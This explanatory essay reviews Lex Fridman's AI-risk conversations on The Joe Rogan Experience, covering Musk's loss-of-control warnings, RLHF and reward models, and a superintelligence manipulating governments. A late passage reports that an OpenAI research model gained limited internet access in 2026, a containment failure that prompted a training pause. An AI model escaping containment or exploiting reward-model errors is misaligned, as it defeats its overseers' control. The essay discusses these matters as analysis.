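# What Lex Fridman Said about AI Risk on The Joe Rogan Experience

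## Fridman, Rogan and Musk's 2018 warning

Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist who now hosts a well-known interview podcast. He has been a guest on *The Joe Rogan Experience* (JRE), Joe Rogan's long-form interview podcast, at least ten times since October 2018, when he was a little-known researcher studying driver behavior. Artificial intelligence was the main subject of his first appearance, and he and Rogan have repeatedly returned to it, including the question of whether advanced machines could end or enslave humanity.

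Fridman received his doctorate from Drexel University in 2014, with a thesis on verifying computer users' identity from their behaviour. A year later he moved to the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he led engineers writing learning algorithms for semi-autonomous cars in collaboration with Toyota. His 2018 paper *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, from the same month as his first appearance on Rogan's podcast, is about "shared autonomy", in which the driver and the software divide the driving between them.

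None of this made him a specialist in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems, including far more capable future ones, from doing serious harm. The two subjects do overlap, and in the 2018 paper Fridman cites his own earlier study of human supervision of opaque AI systems that make life-critical decisions. But a driver supervising a car can see the same road as the car. Rogan was worried about a different problem, how to supervise a machine that outthinks its supervisor.

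### The programme and the visits

Rogan came to podcasting from stand-up comedy, and Fortune (2025) describes him as "massively influential". His interviews are long, unscripted and meandering, usually with a single guest. His September 2018 conversation with Elon Musk covered flamethrowers, tunnels under Los Angeles and chimpanzee warfare as well as AI. Rogan asks a layman's questions and says when something frightens him. Guests have time to explain technical ideas properly, but doubtful claims tend to stand unless Rogan questions them.

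Rogan and Fridman also became friends. Fridman said in the introduction to his interview with Rogan on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Joe Rogan*, that he had followed the JRE for over a decade before getting to know him.

| Episodes | Dates | Main AI subject |
|---|---|---|
| #1188 | October 2018 | AI as a way to understand the human mind |
| #1292; #1422, #1455, #1537; #1600, #1696 | 2019; 2020; 2021 | Robots, present harms and the distant prospect of machine takeover |
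| #1824; #1934 | 2022; 2023 | ChatGPT and the control of superintelligence |
| #2260 | 22 January 2025 | — |

OGJRE's *Joe Rogan & Lex Fridman*, a page in an archive of clips from the show, credits Fridman with nine appearances, which matches his visits up to 2023. Of these, #1292 and #1600 are the least well documented. TheTVDB's *#2260* (2025), an episode listing, lists a tenth visit with a running time of 201 minutes but no topics. It appears to be his latest as of December 2026.

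The description of episode #1188 here comes from a Podcast Mentions summary, *JRE 1188 Exploring the Boundaries of AI with Lex Fridman and Joe Rogan*. According to the summary, Fridman treats AI as a way to reverse-engineer the brain. Most of what he said on the show is available in writing only as machine-made transcripts, many of which don't name the speakers. Quotations from him keep the transcripts' wording.

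### What Musk told Rogan

On 7 September 2018, weeks before Fridman's first visit, Musk appeared on JRE #1169. He ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had been warning about AI for years. In The Singju Post's transcript, Rogan tells Musk that he had not considered the danger until he talked to the writer Sam Harris, and that Harris and Musk now terrified him.

Warnings of this kind use three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Musk spoke more loosely, but his argument moves from AGI towards superintelligence and existential risk. He said people are the "biological bootloader" for AI, meaning the small program that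 starts a larger one. In his account, people build steadily greater intelligence, and the non-human share grows until humans hold a very small part of the total. When Rogan suggested that such a system could improve itself, Musk agreed and compared the result to a black hole, where nobody can see past the event horizon.

Musk named two dangers, misuse and loss of control. He said AI would be a tempting weapon and that, before more serious systems arrived, the most likely harm would come from people using it against each other. He treated loss of control as certain: "It could be terrible and it could be great", but "we will not control it." He did not explain why control was bound to fail. An agreement between governments might restrain the use of AI weapons, but it would do little about a system that nobody controls. Musk also gave no date, which makes his warning hard to assess as a forecast.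 When Rogan asked whether the point of no return was years or decades away, Musk answered only that it was not necessarily a doomsday countdown.

Rogan pictured an AI that looks at human wars and pollution and decides people are not worth keeping. Musk replied by asking how much people think about chimpanzees. On this view, a machine could be dangerous to humans without hating them, because it might give them little thought.

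Musk's account of regulation was the most fully argued part of the conversation. Normally, he said, a new technology first injures or kills people. Public outcry follows, then an investigation, a committee, rulemaking and finally oversight, a process that takes many years. Carmakers fought seat-belt rules for more than a decade even though the safety data were clear. A society can absorb that delay when each accident is limited and the next car can be built better. Musk argued that it could not do so with AI, because regulation that came ten years after the technology became dangerous would be too late.

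Musk had therefore asked for something earlier and milder, a government committee that would gain "insight" before anyone attempted oversight and propose rules only once it understood the technology. He said he had warned President Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all fifty state governors about the danger. By Musk's account, Obama listened, but nothing came of it. Officials either did not understand the danger, did not think it was near, or did not know what to do. Rogan wondered whether companies could agree on limits themselves, much as they accept bans on dumping toxic waste at sea, and said he would rather Musk handled it than the government. Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies. He said that years of this had left him with a "fatalistic attitude", and that AI now worried him less than it once had.

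The remaining option was to join the machines. Musk's company Neuralink was developing a high-bandwidth connection between brain and computer. He argued that a person with a phone is already a kind of cyborg, since the phone remembers and calculates for its owner, but that the link between them is slow because people enter information by typing with their thumbs. With a fast enough link, AI would become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which supplies drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does the thinking. Musk said the cortex already spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, and he hoped the AI layer would stay bound to the other two in the same way. If billions of people took part, he reasoned, the future would reflect the sum of what they wanted.

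Musk's step from bandwidth to control is doubtful, because a fast connection lets a person exchange more with an AI system but does not determine which controls the other. Musk had also just said that humans would certainly not control AI, yet a future made from the sum of human wishes sounds much like human control. He presented merging as probably the best outcome available, but Neuralink had not yet shown that it could make merging possible.

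Much of the press focused on the puff Musk took from a joint of marijuana and tobacco during the recording. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga*, a South African article whose title uses a local word for cannabis, complained that his comments on AI "got lost in the smoke". Fridman came on the show a few weeks later and gave Rogan a less alarmed view of AI than Musk's.

### The Autopilot study

Fridman had not met Musk yet. Their connection began in 2019 with a paper on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Automation researchers had long found that people who monitor a machine that mostly works grow complacent and stop paying attention. Federal investigators had raised the same concern after Josh Brown died when his Tesla, with Autopilot active, struck a turning truck.

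Fridman's group at MIT put cameras in Teslas and recorded drivers on ordinary trips. The resulting paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, covers drivers who used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, identified 8,729 "tricky situations", and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. In *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Rei gave the breakdown for a slightly lower count of situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and reacted promptly in 4.5%, while 4.9% were classed as "other". No driver reacted slowly or missed the hazard. The researchers concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed what mattered and chose sensibly when to take over.

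Musk quoted the abstract on Twitter, but specialists were much less impressed. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the federal road-safety agency, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticised its methods and small sample. Many of the nearly nineteen thousand disengagements came from the same people, and a claim about drivers in general depends on how many drivers took part and how the researchers found them. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman should have sought peer review before press coverage. He blocked her on Twitter, according to Edward Niedermeyer's article in The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*.

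Niedermeyer's own objections were mainly about recruitment. MIT had screened the short-term participants for criminal and driving records and trained them more thoroughly than an ordinary buyer. The long-term participants owned their Teslas, and the researchers had found some of them through online forums where users were very enthusiastic about the company. Such drivers had reason to drive more carefully than usual. He granted that the researchers had warned against sweeping conclusions and that Musk had left those warnings out. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too, and that this had affected his view.

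Another weakness of the design is that it starts from disengagements, so it can miss hazards that the driver never noticed and the car happened to survive. The paper itself raises the possibility that drivers stayed alert because Autopilot was imperfect and they had learned where it failed. If so, their attention could fade as the software improved.

Later work from the same MIT project points that way. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) modelled where drivers looked around the time of 290 disengagements. Bryan Reimer and Bruce Mehler, two of the four authors, had published with Fridman before. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer, most often down or at the centre screen, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds, as Electrek reported. This makes the 2019 paper's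 reassuring conclusion harder to extend beyond the drivers it studied, though it does not refute the result, since a driver can glance at a screen and still catch the next hazard.

The study also led to an interview with Musk. In the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman said that Tesla had approached him after the paper came out, and that he had kept control of the questions and of what he released. He said he had never owned a Tesla, held its stock or taken its money for research. He also said he thought cameras watching the driver would help in both the short and the long term. Musk thought the software would soon make them pointless, and compared a human driver to an elevator operator with a lever. Musk said he would be shocked if human intervention was not making the car less safe by the following year. In 2021, Electrek was still reminding owners that they were responsible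 for the car and had to watch the road.

Fridman's podcast audience grew sharply after the interview. He left the AgeLab for an unpaid role in MIT's aeronautics department, and the study was later removed from MIT's website. By 2022 he was a research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

### How much of an expert?

Rogan presented Fridman to JRE listeners as an authority, billing him in *#1824* as a scientist and researcher in artificial intelligence and autonomous vehicles. The Stanford neuroscientist Andrew Huberman called him an expert on AI and robotics in the notes to Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman*. Some researchers objected to his being treated as an authority. In an April 2023 Business Insider profile, Julia Black quoted the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who said some academics feared that Fridman was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation".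 An anonymous AI researcher thought Fridman might have given up academic rigour in pursuit of fame. Black left open whether he had the credentials to be a figurehead for technology.

Colleagues at MIT have defended Fridman. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, told the Boston Globe in 2024 that Fridman was helping people understand science and was at a higher intellectual level than many journalists who cover it. Sertac Karaman, the director of Fridman's laboratory, has praised his ideas and research. Wilczek and the critics could both be right, since he was judging Fridman as a communicator and they were mostly judging him as a scientist.

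Neither side was assessing his views on existential risk. Fridman had trained and used neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn from data, so he could tell Rogan from experience what they did well and badly in 2018. His research on drivers and cars did not cover whether a superintelligence would arrive or whether anyone could control it, so his title adds little weight to his arguments on those questions.

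## 2018 to 2021: present harms, distant doom and robots

On Fridman's first visit, Rogan described two camps in the argument about AI. One expects AI to become sentient, improve its own design and turn into something like a god within a short time. The other thinks this is so far beyond present technology that even speculating about it is ludicrous. Fridman said people needed to strike a balance, and then spent most of the conversation on what AI systems could and could not do in 2018.

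OGJRE has a clip of the exchange without an episode number, but it almost certainly comes from JRE #1188. The Podcast Mentions summary of that episode covers the same topics, including bias learned from human data and the games of chess and Go. Rogan also says he saw a parkour video from the robot maker Boston Dynamics "the other day", and that video came out in October 2018, the same month as the episode.

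### Near-term harms and distant ones

Fridman granted that the long-term threats would "overpower everything" if they came about. Even a small chance of losing everything might outweigh a certain but limited harm, so he needed a reason to put present harms first beyond the fact that they are present.

Fridman's reason was that thinking too much about the "encroaching doom of humanity" is paralysing and turns people off the ideas altogether. But he also called the subject appealing, a black hole that pulls people in. These are different complaints, since paralysis would make people avoid the subject rather than dwell on it. His example was Sam Harris, the writer who had first frightened Rogan about AI, and Harris plainly fits the second complaint. Fridman said that Harris and others spent a great deal of time on distant dangers and very little on what AI might soon do, good or bad. He added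 that they were not wrong to discuss those dangers.

The near-term danger Fridman explained was unfairness. People were handing more decisions to AI systems, such as who gets a loan or which jobs LinkedIn recommends. Those systems learn from records of what people have done. Suppose a bank's staff have long refused applicants from certain districts more often than the applicants' finances justified. A program trained on the bank's files will learn that the district predicts refusal, and will continue the pattern. Removing race from the files may not help much if the district predicts race well.

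Fridman made the same argument about criminal courts, saying that a program that helps judges or juries decide guilt or a penalty will carry forward any discrimination in the court records. Rogan asked whether he meant racial and economic bias, and Fridman agreed and added geographic bias.

American courts were already using such software. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scored defendants in Broward County, Florida, on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for either group. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score cannot in general be fair in both ways when the groups reoffend at different rates. Fridman had said that systems carry bias forward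 "if we're not careful", but even a careful court would have to choose which kind of fairness it wanted.

### Does talk of doom crowd out present harms?

Fridman's complaint was common among people who study AI. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews published in 2022, includes the view that stories about superintelligence are important but may distract from pressing issues. One interviewee, a humanities scholar, said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, two prominent writers on existential risk, contain wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this did not mean the greatest risk lay there. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* went further, telling readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and calling such narratives "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) places the editorial among several attempts to push existential risk aside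 after governments had begun to discuss it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provided the first good evidence on whether the distraction was real. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run in February, May and June 2024. All the participants were American except for half of the May sample, who were British. Some read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

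Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The doom headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If Fridman was right, they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

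| Rating of immediate harms | First test | June 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 in February (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Size of impact (1–10) | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The figures show how far readers of the doom headlines differed from the control group. The p-values, which Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran, give the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Only the May result for impact is in the direction that would support Fridman. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the effect did not reappear in the larger June sample. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

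These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about Harris, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, while a speaker with three hours on a podcast or a legislature with a crowded calendar has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than listening to Harris for years. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

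The claim about paralysis has somewhat better support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. One of several reasons the paper suggests is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, which is close to what Fridman told Rogan. But a message may also fail to mobilise people because they find it implausible, not because it paralyses them. Participants in the Zurich experiments gave existential harms a low likelihood, which fits that explanation at least as well as it fits paralysis.

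### How neural networks learned in 2018

Fridman also had a technical reason for calm. He told Rogan that neural networks had been around since the 1940s and had been through two "AI winters", periods of disappointment that followed hype. He thought 2018 was another period of hype, though the recent improvements were real and exciting. A network starts with more or less random connections between its simple units, and training adjusts them until the network can interpret the data it receives.

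He said there were only two ways to do this. The first needs examples that people have labelled. To teach a network to tell cats from dogs, someone has to collect 10,000 pictures of each and mark which is which. He thought this was a poor way to reach greater intelligence, because it produced systems for narrow tasks, such as sorting pictures or approving loans. Fridman, a researcher who worked on cars, argued that it could not even produce self-driving ones.

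The alternative was self-play, in which copies of a system improve by competing with each other, without human examples. It suits chess and Go because their rules are complete, so a computer can play millions of games and determine for certain who won each. Fridman called the idea beautiful and surprising, and credited it with Google DeepMind's victory over the world champion at Go. That simplifies the history a little, because AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained on human games and then improved by playing itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero used no human games and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to nil.

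Fridman used a fighting example for Rogan, a UFC mixed martial arts commentator. He said two networks could play the UFC video game against each other until they were the best fighters ever seen in it. But nobody knew how to transfer that skill to a body in a real cage, because the networks would have learned it in a simulation.

He left out a third method, training on unlabelled text, which produced the language models he later discussed with Rogan.

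While explaining bias, Fridman had also said that there was no way for current systems to gain "greater intelligence than the data we provide them with". This combines two claims. The first, that a program inherits the prejudices in its training data, is often true. The second, that it can never do better than the people who supplied the data, contradicts his own account of self-play. According to Podcast Mentions, he also praised game-playing systems for solutions that top players found unexpected and ingenious. He probably meant the limit to apply only to networks trained on labelled examples. But even a network that learns from many people's examples can average out some of their mistakes and do better than any one of them.

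Later training methods removed much of the remaining limit. Developers now train a model on a vast amount of human writing, then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as calculations or code. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The automatic check plays the same role as the rules did in Go, and it lets a model improve in mathematics and programming beyond the examples it began with.

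Google DeepMind gave an early demonstration in July 2024 with AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems by trial and error, using the proof-checking program Lean to verify its attempts. AlphaProof and a companion geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal standard, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The organisers set new problems each year, so the programs could not have copied the solutions from their training data.

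Fridman's limit was wrong as a general statement about AI. His claim that a system needs somewhere to practise to surpass its teachers was more defensible, but he underestimated how many subjects could provide such a place.

### The robots on Rogan's phone

Robots alarmed Rogan more than software did. He said he looked at Boston Dynamics' Instagram page every day, and its engineers seemed to him to be "engineering our demise". Fridman knew something about the company because its chief executive, Marc Raibert, had spoken to a class he taught. He mentioned that Raibert called himself the bad boy of robotics, and Rogan objected at some length to anyone using such a title for himself.

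Fridman answered that the robots weren't learning. Engineers had written their control programs by hand, an approach researchers call "good old-fashioned AI". A robot had hydraulics, electric motors and 20 to 30 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts could move), and the program calculated how to move them all efficiently. In 2017 Musk had joked that one of these robots would soon move so fast that people would need a strobe light to see it. Fridman thought the fear behind such remarks came from imagining a robot as a puppy that stumbles about harmlessly at first, works things out for itself and then suddenly outruns everyone. A Boston Dynamics robot of 2018 improved only when its engineers improved it. It could do a backflip, but reliably picking up a water bottle was still a largely unsolved problem, and roboticists did not know how to make a robot learn to do it.

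Rogan accepted the description but said it missed the point, because people were afraid of what would happen when robot bodies and learning systems were combined. A machine might then have an athletic body, the ability that beat humans at Go, a command of language, and perhaps even jealousy and anger. It could carry the biases Fridman had just described and act on them by itself. Each part was still crude, he said, but the robots were getting better every year.

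Rogan's reply was good, because Fridman had described the state of robotics in 2018 and Rogan was asking where it was heading. The convergence had already started. In July 2018 OpenAI showed a robot hand that had learned in simulation to turn a block in its fingers and could then do it with a real block. OpenAI had randomly varied the friction, weights and lighting in the simulation, so that the real world was roughly one more variation to the trained network. The hand performed a single task, and Fridman was right that nobody had a general method, but "we don't know how to do that" was already too strong.

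By 2026 learning had become a normal way to control robots, including those of Boston Dynamics. The company trains both its four-legged robot Spot and its humanoid Atlas with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which successful behaviour earns a numerical reward. In 2025 Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute showed an Atlas walking, crouching and handling objects, controlled by a single learned model. The demonstration shows that Rogan's forecast was a better guide to the following years than Fridman's description, though it does not establish how dependable the robot would be in an unfamiliar kitchen.

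Neither man's point about robots has much bearing on Musk's main fear, however. Musk had told Rogan that people would lose control of something far more intelligent than themselves. Such a system would not need a robot body, because it could act through computer networks or through people who did what it asked. Whether a robot learns to walk or relies on hand-written code is therefore only weak evidence for or against Musk's view.

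### Living with robots in 2021

Fridman kept returning to robots on the show. JRE #1600, in 2021, covered machine learning, self-driving cars and the ethics of AI. Neither that episode nor #1292 is documented well enough to show whether his view of the distant danger had changed. By JRE #1696, in August 2021, he was talking about robots that would live close to people.

Fridman described safety in the home as depending on predicting how people will move. A factory can protect its workers by putting a robot arm behind a fence and stopping it when someone opens the gate. A robot in a home has no fence, and the people around it include children who run and old people who fall. It has to judge where a person is about to step or reach, and move accordingly. Self-driving cars face a similar problem near pedestrians, which Fridman knew from his work at MIT.

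This put him at odds with Boston Dynamics over whether people should touch Spot. The company was sensibly cautious because the robot is heavy, its leg joints can trap fingers, and its main work, inspecting industrial sites, doesn't require people to touch it. But Fridman wanted robots as companions, and a robot that people must keep away from makes a poor companion. Keeping people at a distance makes today's robot safer, but it also delays work on one that is safe to touch.

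He also described how Tesla improved its driving software. When the software makes a mistake, or a driver takes over, the car can send a recording to the company. Engineers look for similar scenes from other cars, add the correct labels, retrain the network and send the new version to the fleet, and the process repeats. The network still learns from labelled examples, the method he had thought inadequate for self-driving cars in 2018, but the cars keep recording unusual cases that a fixed collection of pictures would miss.

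The loop may also explain why someone who worked on cars would worry less than Musk did. Car engineers expect failures and use them to improve the next version, but Musk had argued that with AI the correction could come too late.

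## 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT and the control of superintelligence

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Fridman returned to Rogan's studio two months later for JRE #1934. Upcarta's episode listing, *#1934* (2023), gives the date as 31 January. Rogan opened by asking what Fridman's "AI people" had done and said ChatGPT scared him. The sports site EssentiallySports reported Rogan's suspicion of it.

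Rogan had last hosted Fridman on 26 May 2022, in JRE #1824, six months before ChatGPT came out. The show note for that episode lists Fridman's credentials but no topics, so #1934 is the main record of his views in these two years. It is also the most technical of the conversations, because when Fridman offered to skip the details, Rogan told him to include them.

### How Fridman explained ChatGPT

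In The Joe Rogan Experience's *Transcript for #1934*, Fridman begins with GPT-3, a neural network OpenAI had released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Given "the war began in 1939 and ended in", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually follows in the text. People don't have to label the text, so this method avoided the limits Fridman had described to Rogan in 2018.

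Fridman called GPT-3 "impressive, but dumb in a lot of ways". He thought part of the improvement since then came from training on computer code. OpenAI had trained a version called Codex on programs, and he considered it "probably the smartest neural network currently". A program works only if its steps come in the right order and each has what it needs from the steps before, just as a sentence about a war makes sense only if the war starts before it ends. Fridman suggested that learning to write code teaches a network "something like reasoning".

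He called this an intuition, and it has held up fairly well. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), by Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, compared models trained with and without code. Adding code improved results on reasoning tasks in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, which is too small a gain to explain the whole difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

Fridman also admitted that researchers did not fully understand their own success: "We're like intuiting why this works so well." Rogan found this the most frightening part of the explanation and said it was "too close to human thinking". Outsiders lacked some details only because OpenAI had not released a paper on ChatGPT. More seriously, OpenAI's own engineers could not fully explain why the network reasoned well, so they would also struggle to predict where it would reason badly.

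### Five answers, ten comparisons

The remaining steps shaped the network's behaviour. People wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the network to imitate them. Fridman compared this to pointing "this giant Titanic of a neural network" in the right direction. Then people ranked the network's own answers, and OpenAI trained it further to produce answers like those ranked highest. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

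When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said the training method was nearly the same as for InstructGPT, an earlier model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the InstructGPT method, which used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples and about 33,000 for the rankings. Fridman's outline matches the paper's, but he told Rogan that a very large number of people did the ranking full time, whereas the InstructGPT team hired about forty contractors. OpenAI may have used more for ChatGPT.

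In Fridman's example, a rater ranks five answers to a request for a joke in the style of Joe Rogan. If the ranking from best to worst is A to E, it gives ten comparisons, because A is preferred to four others, B to three, C to two and D to one. In general, ranking *k* answers gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. This uses the rater's time efficiently, and people usually find it easier to say which of two jokes is funnier than to score each out of ten.

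OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to turn those preferences into scores. The difference between two scores gives the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The rater chose A, so training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the rater had chosen B, training would have pushed them closer together. After many thousands of these corrections, the reward model can score an answer no person has seen.

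Training can now continue without a rater. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. OpenAI also penalised the chatbot for drifting too far from the version trained on written examples. Without that penalty, it could learn to produce odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Fridman told Rogan that none of this had added much knowledge, because the knowledge was already in GPT-3. The InstructGPT results support him. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation needed to train GPT-3. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

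Fridman said of the written examples, "So that's the alignment". Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. In a chatbot that writes jokes, human examples and rankings achieve much of this. But RLHF rewards whatever the raters approve of. A rater can tell whether a joke is funny, but not whether a superintelligence's plan for the economy would work, and may well rank a persuasive bad plan above a good one that is hard to follow. RLHF therefore leaves open Musk's question of how people could control something far more intelligent than themselves.

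It also gives power to whoever instructs the raters. Rogan raised a version of this problem. Gordon Ryan, a Brazilian jiu-jitsu champion, had asked ChatGPT to criticise him and then Anthony Fauci, the immunologist who had advised the US government on COVID-19. ChatGPT readily criticised Ryan but not Fauci. Rogan thought somebody had manipulated it. Fridman agreed that OpenAI had added restrictions, but said the cause might be the training data, since it included Wikipedia, a good deal of the *New York Times* and pages linked from Reddit, which leaned left. He thought training on more politically diverse text could fix the problem.

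Rogan's producer, Jamie Vernon, then tried the questions again and got a fairer description of Ryan and some mild criticism of Fauci. "So it's learning," Rogan said. ChatGPT almost certainly had not learned from their questions, because its parameters do not change while people talk to it. Vernon had noticed that the version date at the bottom of the page had changed from 9 January to 30 January, so OpenAI had updated the program. ChatGPT's answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

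### The company in the boardroom

Fridman's largest fear was an extreme form of the same problem. He asked Rogan to imagine sitting in a boardroom with a superintelligence that the company had not yet released. It could answer any question, plan how to make a great deal of money, and work out how to manipulate other governments into a settlement that suited its owners. The owners could slip it into something like TikTok, so that it reached everybody's phone while seeming to do good. It would then control the population, "whether deliberately or not". He called the centralisation of power "the big concern here".

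Musk had told Rogan in 2018 that nobody would control such a system, but in the boardroom Fridman described, the owners control it well enough to use it on everyone else. Fridman did briefly acknowledge Musk's fear. When Rogan imagined self-improving machines that saw no reason to keep people around, Fridman said that was possible. He also listed AI, with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, among the ways an intelligent species might destroy itself. But he did not explain how anyone would prevent these outcomes, and almost all his reassurances were about power.

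Fridman also described a gentler kind of control. He recommended Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which easy sex and drugs keep people content, and asked when anyone inside such a world would notice that it had gone wrong, since every step towards it looks like progress. He worried that people might come to get most of their friendship and intimacy from AI systems. His summary of the novel left out the government, the World State, whose ten Controllers supply the pleasures as a matter of policy. The book is therefore closer to the boardroom than Fridman suggested.

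He had three reasons for hope: almost anyone could build these systems, most people are good, and the people running OpenAI cared about the danger.

### Could anybody build one?

Fridman told Rogan that "you have to be a large company" to train such a system. Less than three minutes later he said, "It's basically anybody can do this," because the method was widely known and computing was getting cheaper. The two statements are consistent only if the second was a forecast that many more people would later be able to do what only a few companies could do in 2023.

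Part of that forecast came true almost at once. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted its parameters online. LLaMA was the first of a large family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, also Chinese, were some months behind the leading public ones.

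But while somebody with a few rented computers can run or adapt an open-weight model, training a leading one from scratch still takes the backing of a very large company or a state. If the handful of organisations that release their weights stopped doing so, "anybody" would have only the models already released.

The gap of some months also leaves out the models that matter most to Fridman's scenario. In 2026 the leading companies had stronger systems than the ones they sold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release. Companies now routinely hold unreleased models more capable than anything their rivals' customers can use, although none of these models is the all-purpose superintelligence Fridman imagined.

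How much a lead of several months matters depends on what the system can do. It hardly matters for a chatbot that writes essays. But a system that could manipulate governments might do so in weeks, and one that could speed up AI research might turn a short lead into a long one. Fridman's reassurance works best if progress is gradual and being first brings little advantage, but his boardroom story assumes that the first owner gains nearly everything.

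Fridman gave another reason for doubt later in the same conversation, when he and Rogan discussed social media. He wanted to move the power to censor from companies to users, but he thought Mastodon, a network with no central owner, was a poor product because "there's not enough centralization to create an awesome product". Similarly, even if good open-weight AI models are free, most people may choose whichever company's product is easiest to use, and that company would then have the users, income and influence.

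### Trusting the people in charge

Fridman told Rogan it was a "great thing" that Altman and other OpenAI leaders "really care about this problem". He said they had been warning about AI from the beginning, as Musk had. Either Fridman or Rogan then remarked that they were concerned while they were building it.

That remark deserved an answer. A person can sincerely fear a technology and still build it, perhaps believing that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. If several companies reason that way, each has a reason to hurry. Fridman also weakened his own argument nearly three hours later, during a discussion of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said that power corrupts, that Musk could be corrupted, and that "any centralized power is going to get corrupted". He made no exception for people with good intentions, and he had earlier used Musk as his example of somebody who cared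 about AI.

OpenAI's later history supports the warning about power more than it supports the trust. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Altman returned to Fridman's own show in March 2024, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* records Fridman asking him, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" Altman replied that neither he nor any other single person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He conceded that the board could legally fire him but that this had not quite worked in practice, which he called a governance failure.

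Two months later Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left that autumn and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

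There is some evidence for that. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A company that didn't care about safety would have been unlikely to accept the delay. But the pause came after containment had failed, and OpenAI decided when to stop and when to start again. Fridman may have been right that Altman and his colleagues cared about safety, but his argument also required them to put it ahead of the company's interests when the two conflicted, and the record on that is mixed.

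### What wide distribution leaves unsolved

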